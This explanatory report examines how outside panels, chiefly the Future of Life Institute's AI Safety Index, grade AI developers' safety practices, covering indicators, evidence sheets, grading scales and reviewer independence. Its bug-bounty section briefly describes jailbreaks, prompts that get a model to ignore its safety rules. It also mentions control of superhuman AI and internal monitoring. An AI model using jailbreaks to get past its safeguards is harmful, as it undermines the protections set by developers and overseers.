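# How expert panels grade AI developers' safety practices, and how far the graders agree

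## Who grades AI developers, and what the grades are meant to show

Since 2023, a small number of nonprofits, university groups and individuals have published scorecards that grade how companies building advanced AI systems handle the risks of those systems. The best known is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The index's fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, ranked Anthropic first of nine companies with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

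The graders work outside the companies and have no right to inspect them. They read what the companies publish, press reports, and the results of public safety tests, and some also send the companies a questionnaire.

### Why outsiders grade

Most of what AI companies do about safety is voluntary. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Apple joined in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their promises or to inform the public about it. There were no penalties either, so a company could sign, change nothing, and still look responsible. The study tried to check the companies'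 compliance using public documents.

Laws have begun to fill some of the gap. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those policies. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must give similar documents to the EU's AI Office. But these rules rely heavily on documents the companies write themselves, so someone still has to assess those documents.

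The companies also control most of the evidence, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company that is bad at safety from one that is only bad at disclosing. For example, Wang and colleagues gave 11 of 16 companies zero on the commitment to protect model weights. A zero means only that the search found no sufficient public documentation, and a company may have reasonable security grounds for not describing its defences. The AI Safety Index leaves out investment in protecting weights because companies so rarely disclose it, so readers can't learn from either scorecard whether the weights are safe.

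The publishers mostly hope to change companies' incentives. A two-page summary of the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025) describes a possible race to the bottom, in which competition pushes companies to put profit ahead of safety, and presents the panel's review as a counterweight. The first edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), also aimed to help the public tell real safety measures from empty claims. Yoshua Bengio, one of its reviewers, argued that such evaluations can hold firms to their commitments and encourage competitors to copy good practice. The grades have another use that depends less on shame, because once one company commits to a measure, its rivals have a harder time calling it impractical.

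It is much less clear whether any of this works. The best evidence comes from a neighbouring project, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Every company in both editions made new information public, so the index seems to have had a real effect, at least on disclosure. The average then fell to about 40 in 2025. Some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to make public, but the researchers had also rewritten the indicators (the defined topics on which they score each company) and made several of them harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the fall.

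The evidence that the AI Safety Index influences companies is mainly a claim by Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute that publishes it. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Tegmark claimed that the institute's survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and cited the fact that more than half of them had answered it. Five of nine companies answered in 2026, a smaller share than the five of eight that answered for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). xAI answered for the 2025 edition but not in 2026. Participation is also weak evidence of influence, since a company can fill in a survey without changing what it does.

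### Written commitments and conduct

Much of the grading concerns safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, add that a framework should also justify why those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI calls its own a "preparedness framework". A framework usually lists risks (such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks), sets thresholds of capability or risk, describes the safeguards the company plans to use, sets conditions for pausing, and gives some account of who decides.

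The central mechanism is an if-then rule. If tests show that a model has reached a given level of dangerous capability, the company must have safeguards of a given strength in place. If it cannot achieve them, it should stop developing or deploying the model until it can. Real frameworks are often vaguer. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish such frameworks. When SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, assessed them, twelve companies had done so. Six others that had promised to, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, had not.

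Graders can assess what a framework's text commits the company to do, or they can assess what the company does. The two assessments can differ greatly, and Stelling and colleagues give xAI as an example. The company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. A draft of the framework also contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. The final version, which xAI released in August 2025, a month after the model, no longer had those thresholds. Someone reading only that version would not learn about the missing model card or the earlier thresholds.

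A company with careful internal practices can also get too low a score because it writes little down. SaferAI accepts this error because it thinks companies should document these practices publicly.

A developer's conduct is hard to establish from outside. In 2022 Anthropic described a practice of open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for dangers that nobody has listed in advance. If the company's current framework omits that practice, a grader may not know whether to give credit for it, because it could be routine by now or an experiment that Anthropic dropped. Partly for this reason, SaferAI, which graded all public documents in 2024, narrowed its later ratings to the frameworks alone.

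One criterion for choosing indicators in the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), according to its full report, was that they should favour demonstrated measures over stated commitments. The index therefore leans toward conduct, but it also grades commitments. Its indicators are grouped into six domains, and each company receives one grade per domain. One domain covers published frameworks, and some indicators in other domains record only whether a company signed a code or endorsed a statement. Much of the evidence about conduct also comes from the companies' own descriptions.

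### The main scorecards

AI Lab Watch is the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman, who listed things AI companies could do to improve safety and scored the companies against the list. *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) announced a new version in May 2025. In the discussion below the announcement, Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why the site had so many numbers if Stein-Perlman did not feel great about them. The reply was that they were much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute. That is a fair defence of a rough measure, but it gives readers no idea how rough the measure is. The site's last update came in September 2025.

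The other is the transparency index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models publishes on its page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The latest edition, from December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, and IBM came first with 95 points. Many of the indicators have little to do with safety in the other scorecards' sense, such as those on the water a company used to train its model and the compensation it pays for licensed data. A high score therefore means that a company is open about its model, but the model could still be dangerous.

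| Scorecard | Publisher | What the grades cover | Who grades | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Safety practices across six domains | A panel of outside experts | Letter grades and a numerical score |
| SaferAI's ratings | SaferAI | The text of published safety frameworks | SaferAI's own researchers | Percentage |
| AI Lab Watch | Stein-Perlman | Actions to avert catastrophic risks | Stein-Perlman | Percentage |
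| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford CRFM | Disclosure about models, their making and their use | University researchers | Points out of 100 |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | Public evidence that companies kept eight commitments | The study's authors | Percentage of 30 yes/no indicators |

The White House study was a one-off and used evidence up to the end of 2024. The AI Safety Index comes out about twice a year, and its coverage and indicators have changed each time.

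| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI (later Z.ai) |
| July 2025 | 7 | 33 | DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | Alibaba Cloud |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | Mistral |

The Future of Life Institute's own accounts of its index differ in small details. The two-page summary of July 2025 has 34 indicators, while the full report has 33. The web page for the July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), dates the first edition to November 2024, while the July 2025 report dates it to December, which fits the earliest press coverage. On 2 December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the Summer 2026 edition among its recent projects and showed no sign of a fifth edition.

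### Three ways of producing a grade

Bug bounties are a convenient example because several scorecards cover them. A bug bounty is a reward a company offers to outsiders who find and report flaws, in this case in an AI system.

In the AI Safety Index, bug bounties are one of six indicators in the Risk Assessment domain. Each reviewer on the panel reads the evidence on all six for a company, then gives the company a single letter grade for the whole domain. The grade is a holistic judgement with no set weights for the indicators, so two reviewers can weigh a bug bounty against, for example, a thin programme of dangerous-capability tests quite differently. The advantage of this method is that an expert can notice when a practice looks good on paper but matters little. The drawback is that readers can't work out the reasons for a grade from the letter, and have only those a reviewer chose to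 write down.

Yes/no coding is at the other extreme. The 2025 transparency index has one question about bounties, which is whether the developer runs a public programme that includes the model. OpenAI got the point and Anthropic did not. Wang and colleagues ask separately whether a company offers any bounties, contests or prizes and whether its existing programme covers AI systems. They chose yes/no questions to make scoring less subjective, and admit that the method loses information.

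Scoring companies on indicators does not remove judgement, either. One of the 30 indicators is whether a company takes steps to protect children. Meta got the point because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though the end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scoring rule was to credit constructive steps whatever else a company was doing. That rule is defensible, but under a stricter one Meta would have scored zero on the same facts.

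SaferAI's criterion-by-criterion scoring falls somewhere in between. Its researchers check a company's framework against 65 requirements, such as whether it defines the maximum risk the company will accept, and give each a percentage for how fully the text meets it. They then combine the percentages using fixed weights. They publish a quotation and their reasoning for every score, so readers can find exactly where they disagree. AI Lab Watch is closest to this type, but one person does the scoring instead of a staff.

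### The grades in the press

Most people who meet these grades meet them in a news story, and the Axios report of July 2026 is a good specimen. Its lead was that companies had weakened their safety pledges. Then came the marks: Anthropic first but with only a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind on C, and three failures, one each from the United States, China and Europe. Movement in the ranking got a line of its own, with Meta up from sixth place to fourth and xAI down from fourth to seventh. (Other outlets work the same way. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) treated the same edition as a safety ranking, and for the previous one Kulp (2025), in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’*, used the image of a school report card and put the worst marks in the headline.)

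Axios gave more caveats than it needed to. It explained that the grades are based largely on public material, and warned that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. It also reported an objection from Mistral, which ranked last, that the method penalises companies that release their model weights for others to adapt and control.

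The size of the differences was left out. In the December 2025 edition, xAI in fourth place and Meta in sixth had been 0.07 points apart, so Meta needed only a small gain to pass xAI. Readers also could not tell whether the seven reviewers had broadly agreed on a C+ for Anthropic or had split between Bs and Ds, because the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

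## What the reviewers are given: indicators, evidence and grading scales

The reviewers' individual grades are confidential, but the Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence the panel read as an appendix to the July 2026 report, so anyone can use it to grade the companies.

### Indicators

The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators, and reviewers don't score any of them separately. The institute describes an indicator as "a collection of facts about the companies". For bug bounties, staff simply write down what they found about each company's programme. (The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses the same word for a question worth one point, so the two are easy to confuse.)

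| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities; trials of whether a model helps people cause harm |
| Current Harms | 9 | Scores on public safety benchmarks; military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | How a framework identifies risks; who makes decisions under it |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities; support for outside safety research |
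| Governance & Accountability | 4 | Legal structure; quality of the whistleblowing policy |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Publishing the standing instructions a model runs on; signing the EU's Code of Practice |

Some of the facts are yes-or-no answers, such as whether a company signed a code. Others fill most of a page, such as OpenAI's record of safety incidents, which includes shootings, deaths and lawsuits. Others are already judgements, such as the scores from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark. It uses models from OpenAI and Meta to rate the answers on four of its five tests, although the index grades both companies.

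Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, so a reviewer who follows them closely will base the governance grade mostly on how a company treats employees who raise concerns.

### How staff collect the evidence

Most of the evidence comes from desk research. The Future of Life Institute's staff read model cards, research papers, policies, interviews with company leaders and testimony to governments. They prefer companies' own documents to secondary reporting, but use investigative journalism to find practices that companies haven't disclosed. They can't independently verify what the companies write, and the institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful.

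On 20 April 2026 the institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters they rarely make public. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing. The rest cover outside testing before release, the use of new models inside the company, and safety practices and teams. This edition added questions about companies' financial and other ties to their outside testers, since a tester that depends on a developer for business may be reluctant to embarrass it.

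Several outside groups contributed material. SaferAI shared the evidence behind its own ratings, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, helped research whistleblowing policies. Staff extended AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research, because that site is out of date and doesn't cover every company.

Evidence collection stopped on 3 June 2026, and the reviewers received the grading sheets the same day. The sheets cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but by the time the grades came out in July, OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 Sol. One company's evidence can also come from more than one model. For xAI, the safety tests are for Grok 4.1 and the benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3.

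In a grading sheet, each indicator has a definition, a paragraph on why it matters and often a summary of related laws, followed by the facts for each company. The paragraphs on why indicators matter aren't neutral. For bug bounties, the institute writes that investing in such programmes indicates openness. The company entries also contain opinions. In Anthropic's entry on existential safety, the institute describes the company as arguably the leading driver of the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Reviewers may agree, but the institute recruited them to make this kind of judgement themselves.

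The sheets also contain some errors. On HELM Safety, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, which looks more like a failed run than a real result. Its printed average of 0.87 leaves that score out, although the other companies' averages include theirs. With the zero, Gemini's average would be 0.70, close to the lowest average, Mistral's 0.67. On a second Stanford benchmark, Gemini's printed average is lower than all four of its component scores. A detailed survey answer about emergency planning appears under Alibaba Cloud, which didn't return the survey. These errors may not have changed any grade, but a reviewer with nine companies to read about is unlikely to recompute the averages.

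### One indicator, two companies

The bug-bounty indicator is mainly about flaws in how a model behaves, not ordinary software bugs. The main examples are jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers these facts, among others, about OpenAI and xAI:

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Biological risks from GPT-5.5 | Conventional security flaws; model behaviour is out of scope |
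| Duration | 23 April to 22 June 2026 | Ongoing |
| Top reward | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Response time | Not specified | About a day to assess a report and three weeks to resolve it |
| Confidentiality | A non-disclosure agreement covers all findings | Findings stay confidential until xAI closes the report |

On most rows, xAI's programme looks at least as good. It is permanent, its maximum reward is nearly as high, and its response time is known. But it excludes model behaviour, the indicator's main subject, so a reviewer who follows the definition should give xAI very little credit.

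OpenAI's programme addresses the right problem, but it covers only one kind of risk, lasts two months, and doesn't let participants publish what they find. It was still running when the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the sheet has no results from it.

The definition doesn't settle how much credit OpenAI should get for this. One reviewer might see a well-aimed search for the most dangerous kind of misuse, and another might see a short contest with secret results. OpenAI got a C+ for Risk Assessment and xAI got a D-, but those grades also reflect the other five indicators. Much of the gap probably comes from xAI's thinner safety testing, which one reviewer said had "gaping holes".

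The institute's summary doesn't always match its sheets. It lists bug bounties that "cover catastrophic risk factors" among Meta's achievements, but according to the sheet Meta's programme covers only privacy and security issues.

### What separates a B from a C

Each grading sheet ends with an empty box for every company and a one-line description of each letter from A to F. These are meant to be absolute standards, so a company shouldn't get a better grade just because its rivals are worse. In Risk Assessment, the Future of Life Institute distinguishes a B from a C as follows:

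| | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | "Robust" | "Partial" |
| Validity and elicitation | "good" | "uneven" |
| Outside scrutiny | "limited external review" | "little external input" |
| Serious harms | "well-controlled" | "mostly controlled" |

Validity is whether a test measures the danger it is supposed to measure. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it tools or testing a version without safety training.

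The scale works reasonably well at the bottom. An F means "no credible assessment", and almost every entry for Mistral in this domain is "Not Mentioned", which clearly doesn't merit a B. But the B and C descriptions differ only in degree, and no examples show where "good" ends and "uneven" begins. The scale also has no rule for a company that fits the B description on one row and the C description on another, which must be common. Reviewers can add a plus or minus, but the scale doesn't define either.

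The row on outside scrutiny is the hardest to apply. The description of a D includes "no external review", and staff found no mention of any of the nine companies commissioning an independent review of its safety evaluations. Under a strict reading, no company could get a B or a C. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, so reviewers probably either counted outside testing as a form of review or let strong internal testing make up for the lack of one, which are both sensible but different standards.

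The last row has another problem. The domain is about how well a company looks for dangers, but the scale also covers how well it controls them, and an A requires "no serious harm potential". Taken literally, this means a company could not get an A if its thorough testing found a dangerous ability. OpenAI classes GPT-5.5 as "High" capability in biology, so the model could hardly meet that condition however well OpenAI tested it.

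Reviewers do not always apply a grade definition strictly, even when it seems clear. In the Safety Frameworks domain, an F means "no credible framework". Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework of their own, but both got a D- because reviewers gave them some credit for having safety teams and for signing a set of Chinese industry commitments. DeepSeek had signed the same commitments but got an F.

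The sheets include provisions from the EU's Code of Practice and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so reviewers have firmer standards to compare a company against. The institute tells reviewers to treat these provisions as background, not as an official rubric.

### Missing evidence

The index has no single rule on whether a company should lose marks when staff find nothing. In one case, a lack of information helps the company. This is the Current Harms indicator on fine-tuning, which is further training that can remove a model's safeguards. If a company publishes nothing about whether outsiders can fine-tune its best models, the Future of Life Institute assumes that they can't.

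In most other cases, staff write "Not Mentioned" or something similar and leave the reviewers to interpret it, which they do differently. On governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate". Others noted that there were also no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, which could count slightly in a company's favour or just mean that nobody had looked.

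The best argument for marking silence down is that leniency would give companies a reason to withhold bad news. Z.ai admitted in its survey response that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing its model. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, staff found no public mention of such testing. All four got an F for Risk Assessment. If reviewers had graded the three silent companies more generously, Z.ai would have done better to say nothing.

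But Z.ai also shows how a company's silence can mislead reviewers. Staff found no public plan for monitoring its models when its own employees use them, but in the survey the company said it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use, keeps them for at least 30 days and analyses them for abnormal activity. If Z.ai hadn't answered, the sheet would have made it look as though it did no such monitoring.

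It makes sense to decide case by case how much a lack of public evidence should count against a company. A public bug bounty only works if outsiders know about it, so if a search doesn't find one, there probably isn't one. Internal monitoring doesn't need publicity, so a lack of public evidence is a much weaker sign that a company doesn't do it.

### Chinese regulation

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to both Chinese companies then in its index, Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek, but cautioned that the index scores companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The Institute also noted that China already had rules for advanced AI, so companies there relied less on voluntary ones.

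The two later editions come with an explanation of Chinese regulation. In the 2026 version, the Future of Life Institute sorts the rules by how binding they are, from national laws with heavy fines down to drafts and policy guidance with no legal force. For reviewers who don't know China, it usefully explains that technical standards that are voluntary on paper can be close to compulsory in practice, because regulators refer to them when judging whether a company has obeyed a binding rule. The institute says it doesn't know whether companies are more likely to follow their own voluntary commitments, which are common in the United States, or Chinese draft laws that aren't yet in force, and it leaves reviewers to decide.

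The indicator for watermarking, which means marking AI-generated content so that people can identify it, is supposed to cover real-world implementation, but the sheet applies a different standard to Chinese companies. For text, it describes Google DeepMind's working system and lists "None found" for Anthropic, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share a single "Yes" because a national standard requires labels and the government has acted against companies that don't comply. The sheet doesn't describe what any of the three has built.

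All three companies got an F in Risk Assessment, where the context gives reviewers little reason to be lenient. No binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the dangers in question, and the relevant local rule, from Shenzhen, doesn't apply to any of the three.

Explaining the law to reviewers makes grades fairer when it corrects a false impression, such as the idea that a company with no published policy operates under no rules. But a law isn't evidence that a company obeys it. American companies get credit for safety frameworks that California now requires them to publish, so it would be more consistent to give credit for legally required practices in every country and ask for the same proof everywhere.

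The panel doesn't seem to have settled on whether to give companies credit for regulation. The institute writes that the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety, which suggests that at least some reviewers gave credit for regulation. Yet in its recommendations to the same companies, the institute criticizes leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity".

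### The institute's own survey and statement

Two of the ten indicators under Information Sharing concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company answered the survey.

| Edition | Answered | Did not answer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek |
| December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud |
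| July 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai | xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral |

The July 2025 row relies on the Future of Life Institute's scorecard, which has a dash in the survey row for the four companies on the right. For the 2024 edition, the clearest clue is that the institute described xAI's failure to respond in 2026 as the company's first since the index began, so xAI presumably responded in 2024 too.

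The Future of Life Institute presents the survey as a way to get a better grade. In December 2025 it listed answering the survey as progress for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recommended it to Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud as one way to improve their scores with "relatively modest effort".

It is hard to see whether answering the survey affects the grades. Google DeepMind's grade for Information Sharing fell from B to C in the edition when it started answering, while Anthropic's stayed at A-. Meta rose from D- to D+ when it first answered, and xAI fell from C to D when it stopped. DeepSeek has not answered in any of these three editions, and its grade went from F to C- and then to D-. The indicators in the domain also changed over this period, so comparing these grades can't isolate the effect of answering.

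There is a good case for giving companies some credit for answering the survey, because the institute publishes the full responses, and a company that answers discloses information it would otherwise have kept private, including some that makes it look bad. But those answers already count as evidence in other domains. Google DeepMind, for instance, shared its whistleblowing policy through the survey, and reviewers could reward that under governance. A separate indicator for answering gives the company credit a second time, which a company that published the same information on its own website would not get.

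The effect on scores is probably small. Reviewers can choose their own weights, but if they all weighted the ten indicators equally, raising one from an F to an A would add 0.4 points to the domain grade and about 0.07 to the overall score. Still, Z.ai, which answered the survey in 2026, finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't.

The other indicator, whether a company endorsed the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, is harder to defend. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute organised the statement itself and added endorsement of it to the index almost at once, since evidence collection for the December 2025 edition ended on 8 November.

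Endorsing the statement on banning superintelligence doesn't share any information about a company's models or practices, which is what the domain is supposed to cover. A company could endorse a ban and change nothing about how it tests its models, whereas the Seoul commitments, which are listed alongside this indicator, included a promise to publish safety frameworks. The indicator also gives companies a reason to agree publicly with the organisation that publishes their grades. Still, someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence could reasonably regard a company's position on a ban as one of the most important facts about it.

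Recording only whether a company signed one statement also misses a lot. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if other leading developers stop at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. This is weaker than supporting a ban but still relevant to safety. The institute could cover the whole range of positions under its existing indicator on public policy, without asking whether companies had signed its own text.

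## Who sits on the panels and what independence means

The Future of Life Institute has called its reviewers independent in every edition of the AI Safety Index. The word can mean at least four things:

- Independence from the companies: no reviewer has a job, income or other stake that depends on how a company does.
- Independence from the publisher: the institute has no hold over the reviewers and doesn't steer their grades.
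- Independence from the other reviewers: each reviewer settles on a grade before learning what the others think.
- Independence of outlook: the panel doesn't consist of people from a single school of thought about AI.

A panel can have one of these kinds of independence without the others. Seven professors with no company ties who never speak to each other may still have learned the same ideas from the same books.

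### Who has served

Eleven people have sat on the four panels. The affiliations below come from each person's most recent biography in the index.

| Reviewer | Affiliation | Field | Dec 2024 | Jul 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | University of Montreal; Mila | AI alignment and extinction risk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tegan Maharaj | HEC Montréal; Mila | Responsible AI development | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
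| Sneha Revanur | Encode | Advocacy for AI regulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stuart Russell | UC Berkeley | Computer science | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Jessica Newman | UC Berkeley | AI governance and policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | AI alignment | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sharon Li | University of Wisconsin-Madison | Reliable machine learning | – | – | Yes | Yes |
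| Yi Zeng | Renmin University; Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | AI safety and ethics | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal; Mila | Machine learning | Yes | – | – | – |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Carnegie Mellon University | Philosophy and AI governance | Yes | – | – | – |
| Robert Trager | University of Oxford | International AI governance | – | – | – | Yes |
| Panel size | | | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

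Krueger, Maharaj, Revanur and Russell have served on every panel. They have filled 16 of the 28 seats, and in July 2025 they were four of the six reviewers. Keeping the same people makes it more likely that a grade of C means the same thing from one edition to the next, but it also gives their standards a lasting influence on the results.

The Future of Life Institute has explained only some of the departures. In its July 2025 report, it wrote that Bengio had stepped back for lack of time and that Kasirzadeh had paused because of a family emergency. Kasirzadeh has not returned. In July 2026 the institute welcomed Trager as a new member but did not explain why Newman and Hadfield-Menell were absent.

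Five of the first panel's seven members had posts at the University of California, Berkeley, or at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. By July 2026, the number had fallen to three of seven. Zeng is the only reviewer based in China, which is home to three of the nine graded companies. Nobody on the latest panel lists a post in the European Union, where Mistral is based.

### How the institute chooses reviewers

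Tegmark invited the first panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the selection favoured distinguished academics and nonprofit leaders to limit conflicts of interest. On its web page for that edition, the institute described this as a preference for academia over industry. For each of the three later editions, its stated criteria were expertise in the subject and "absence of conflicts of interest".

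The Future of Life Institute also wrote in 2024, and again in its July 2025 summary, that the reviewers "volunteered". This suggests, but doesn't confirm, that they grade without pay.

The conflict rule is hard to assess because the institute's descriptions of the panel and the grading process don't define a conflict or say when an old tie stops counting. They also don't mention written declarations or a procedure for excusing a reviewer from grading a particular company. Reviewers do skip some domains, but the institute gives expertise as the reason.

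### Ties to the companies

No reviewer's biography lists a current job at a graded company, which rules out the most obvious conflict of interest. But professors can consult for companies, own shares in them or accept research funding from them, and a list of university posts wouldn't show any of this.

Two panelists' biographies show why a definition of independence would help. Before grading Google DeepMind in 2024, Kasirzadeh was an intern at DeepMind and a visiting faculty researcher at Google. The institute published both facts, and nothing suggests that they affected the grades. A rule against current employment would allow this history, but a rule that covered several past years might not. According to his biography, Trager regularly advises "government and industry leaders". The institute doesn't name the companies or say whether any of them pay him.

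The Future of Life Institute expects more detail from the companies. In its 2026 survey, it asked about their ties to outside testers, and in December 2025 it advised Google DeepMind to make sure that it did not selectively choose and pay its external evaluators. Questions about ties, selection and pay are sensible for anyone who assesses a company, including the index's own reviewers. Publishing a few lines of answers for each reviewer would take very little effort.

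Some reviewers have a stake in the policies under discussion, even if they have none in a company. Revanur founded and leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and one indicator in the index covers how companies engage with proposed safety regulations. Newman took part in the meetings on the EU's Code of Practice, and the index records which companies signed it. Zeng served on China's national committee for AI governance, and reviewers have to decide how much credit Chinese companies deserve for following Chinese rules. It isn't public which reviewers graded the domains that cover these matters. Excluding the three would be a mistake because these roles help qualify them to grade, but readers should know about the roles.

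### Ties to the publisher

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on training large AI models, and TIME reported that the letter had 30,000 signatories. It also organised the Superintelligence Statement.

The Future of Life Institute's leaders use the grades to argue for regulation, and bad grades support that case much better than good ones would. When the July 2025 edition came out, Tegmark said on the institute's page that the findings showed self-regulation wasn't working and that the only solution was "legally binding safety standards". Axios reported that in the July 2026 release he accused AI companies of "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute headed its web page for that edition "Nobody Gets an A".

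This doesn't show that the Future of Life Institute influences the reviewers' grades. But it picks the reviewers, the companies and the indicators, and writes the evidence sheets and the grading scales. In 2024, it also selected one group of reviewers to grade existential safety and another to grade current harms, because their expertise differed. If it had chosen the most worried reviewers for existential safety, the grades in that domain would probably have been lower. It hasn't published who was in either group.

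The institute also applied one rule of its own to the 2024 scores. Companies that didn't engage with its survey lost one grade step in the transparency domain, such as from a C+ to a C. The institute told reviewers about this in advance and asked them not to penalise the same companies again.

The institute also considered giving an extra third of a point to companies with far fewer staff or much weaker models, on the grounds that the largest frontier companies should meet the highest standards. It dropped the idea for simplicity and wrote that this made no difference to the ranking. That can't be right if Zhipu AI would have qualified. Zhipu had 1.11 points and OpenAI had 1.32, so the bonus would have put Zhipu ahead unless OpenAI got it too. In that case, OpenAI would have passed Google DeepMind, which had 1.55. The institute may have been thinking only of xAI, whose position wouldn't have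 changed.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers feel free to disagree with the publisher. In the July 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute quotes a reviewer who called the report's domain on current harms "not a fully representative assessment". Volunteers also have less to lose than paid consultants if the institute doesn't invite them back.

Money could still affect reviewers' independence in other ways. The descriptions of the panel don't cover whether the institute has funded any reviewer's organisation or whether any reviewer has advised the institute, so these ties can't be ruled out.

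### Grading separately

Reviewers had 15 days to grade in July 2025 and 10 days in December 2025. The institute says that each reviewer assigns grades, which it then averages. It doesn't mention a meeting where reviewers discuss grades before assigning them, or a rule against such discussion. Krueger and Maharaj, for example, both belong to Mila and could easily discuss their grades.

Separate grading matters because averaging works best when reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose that the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of seven reviewers is then only about as accurate as the average of 2.5 reviewers whose errors are unrelated. (For n reviewers and a correlation of r, the equivalent number is n / (1 + (n − 1)r).)

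The real correlation could be higher or lower than 0.3, but it is unlikely to be zero. Even reviewers who never speak to each other read the same grading sheets, so a mistake or slanted description can mislead them all in the same direction.

SaferAI's scorers work as a team. One researcher scored three of the four parts of each safety framework and another scored the fourth. Two more then checked everything, and the team revised the scores until, as Stelling and colleagues put it, "disagreements were minimal". This process is good for catching mistakes and treating companies consistently, but it produces one team's view. Agreement reached this way is much weaker evidence for the scores than agreement among four people who had each scored the frameworks independently.

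### Does a worried panel grade too harshly?

Several of the reviewers share the institute's concern about catastrophic risk, and a critic could build an argument on that:

1. Most of the reviewers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Experts who think so demand more of AI companies than other experts would.
3. Averaging can't remove a tendency that most reviewers share.
4. So the published grades are too low.

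Some of the reviewers are very worried. Krueger works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. Russell said on the Future of Life Institute page in July 2025 that companies were building systems "over which we will inevitably lose control". But Maharaj's comment on the institute's page for December 2025 was about surveillance, suicide and psychosis linked to chatbots, which are already happening. The other four members of the latest panel work on AI safety or governance, which suggests that they take the risks seriously, but their biographies don't show how likely they think a catastrophe is.

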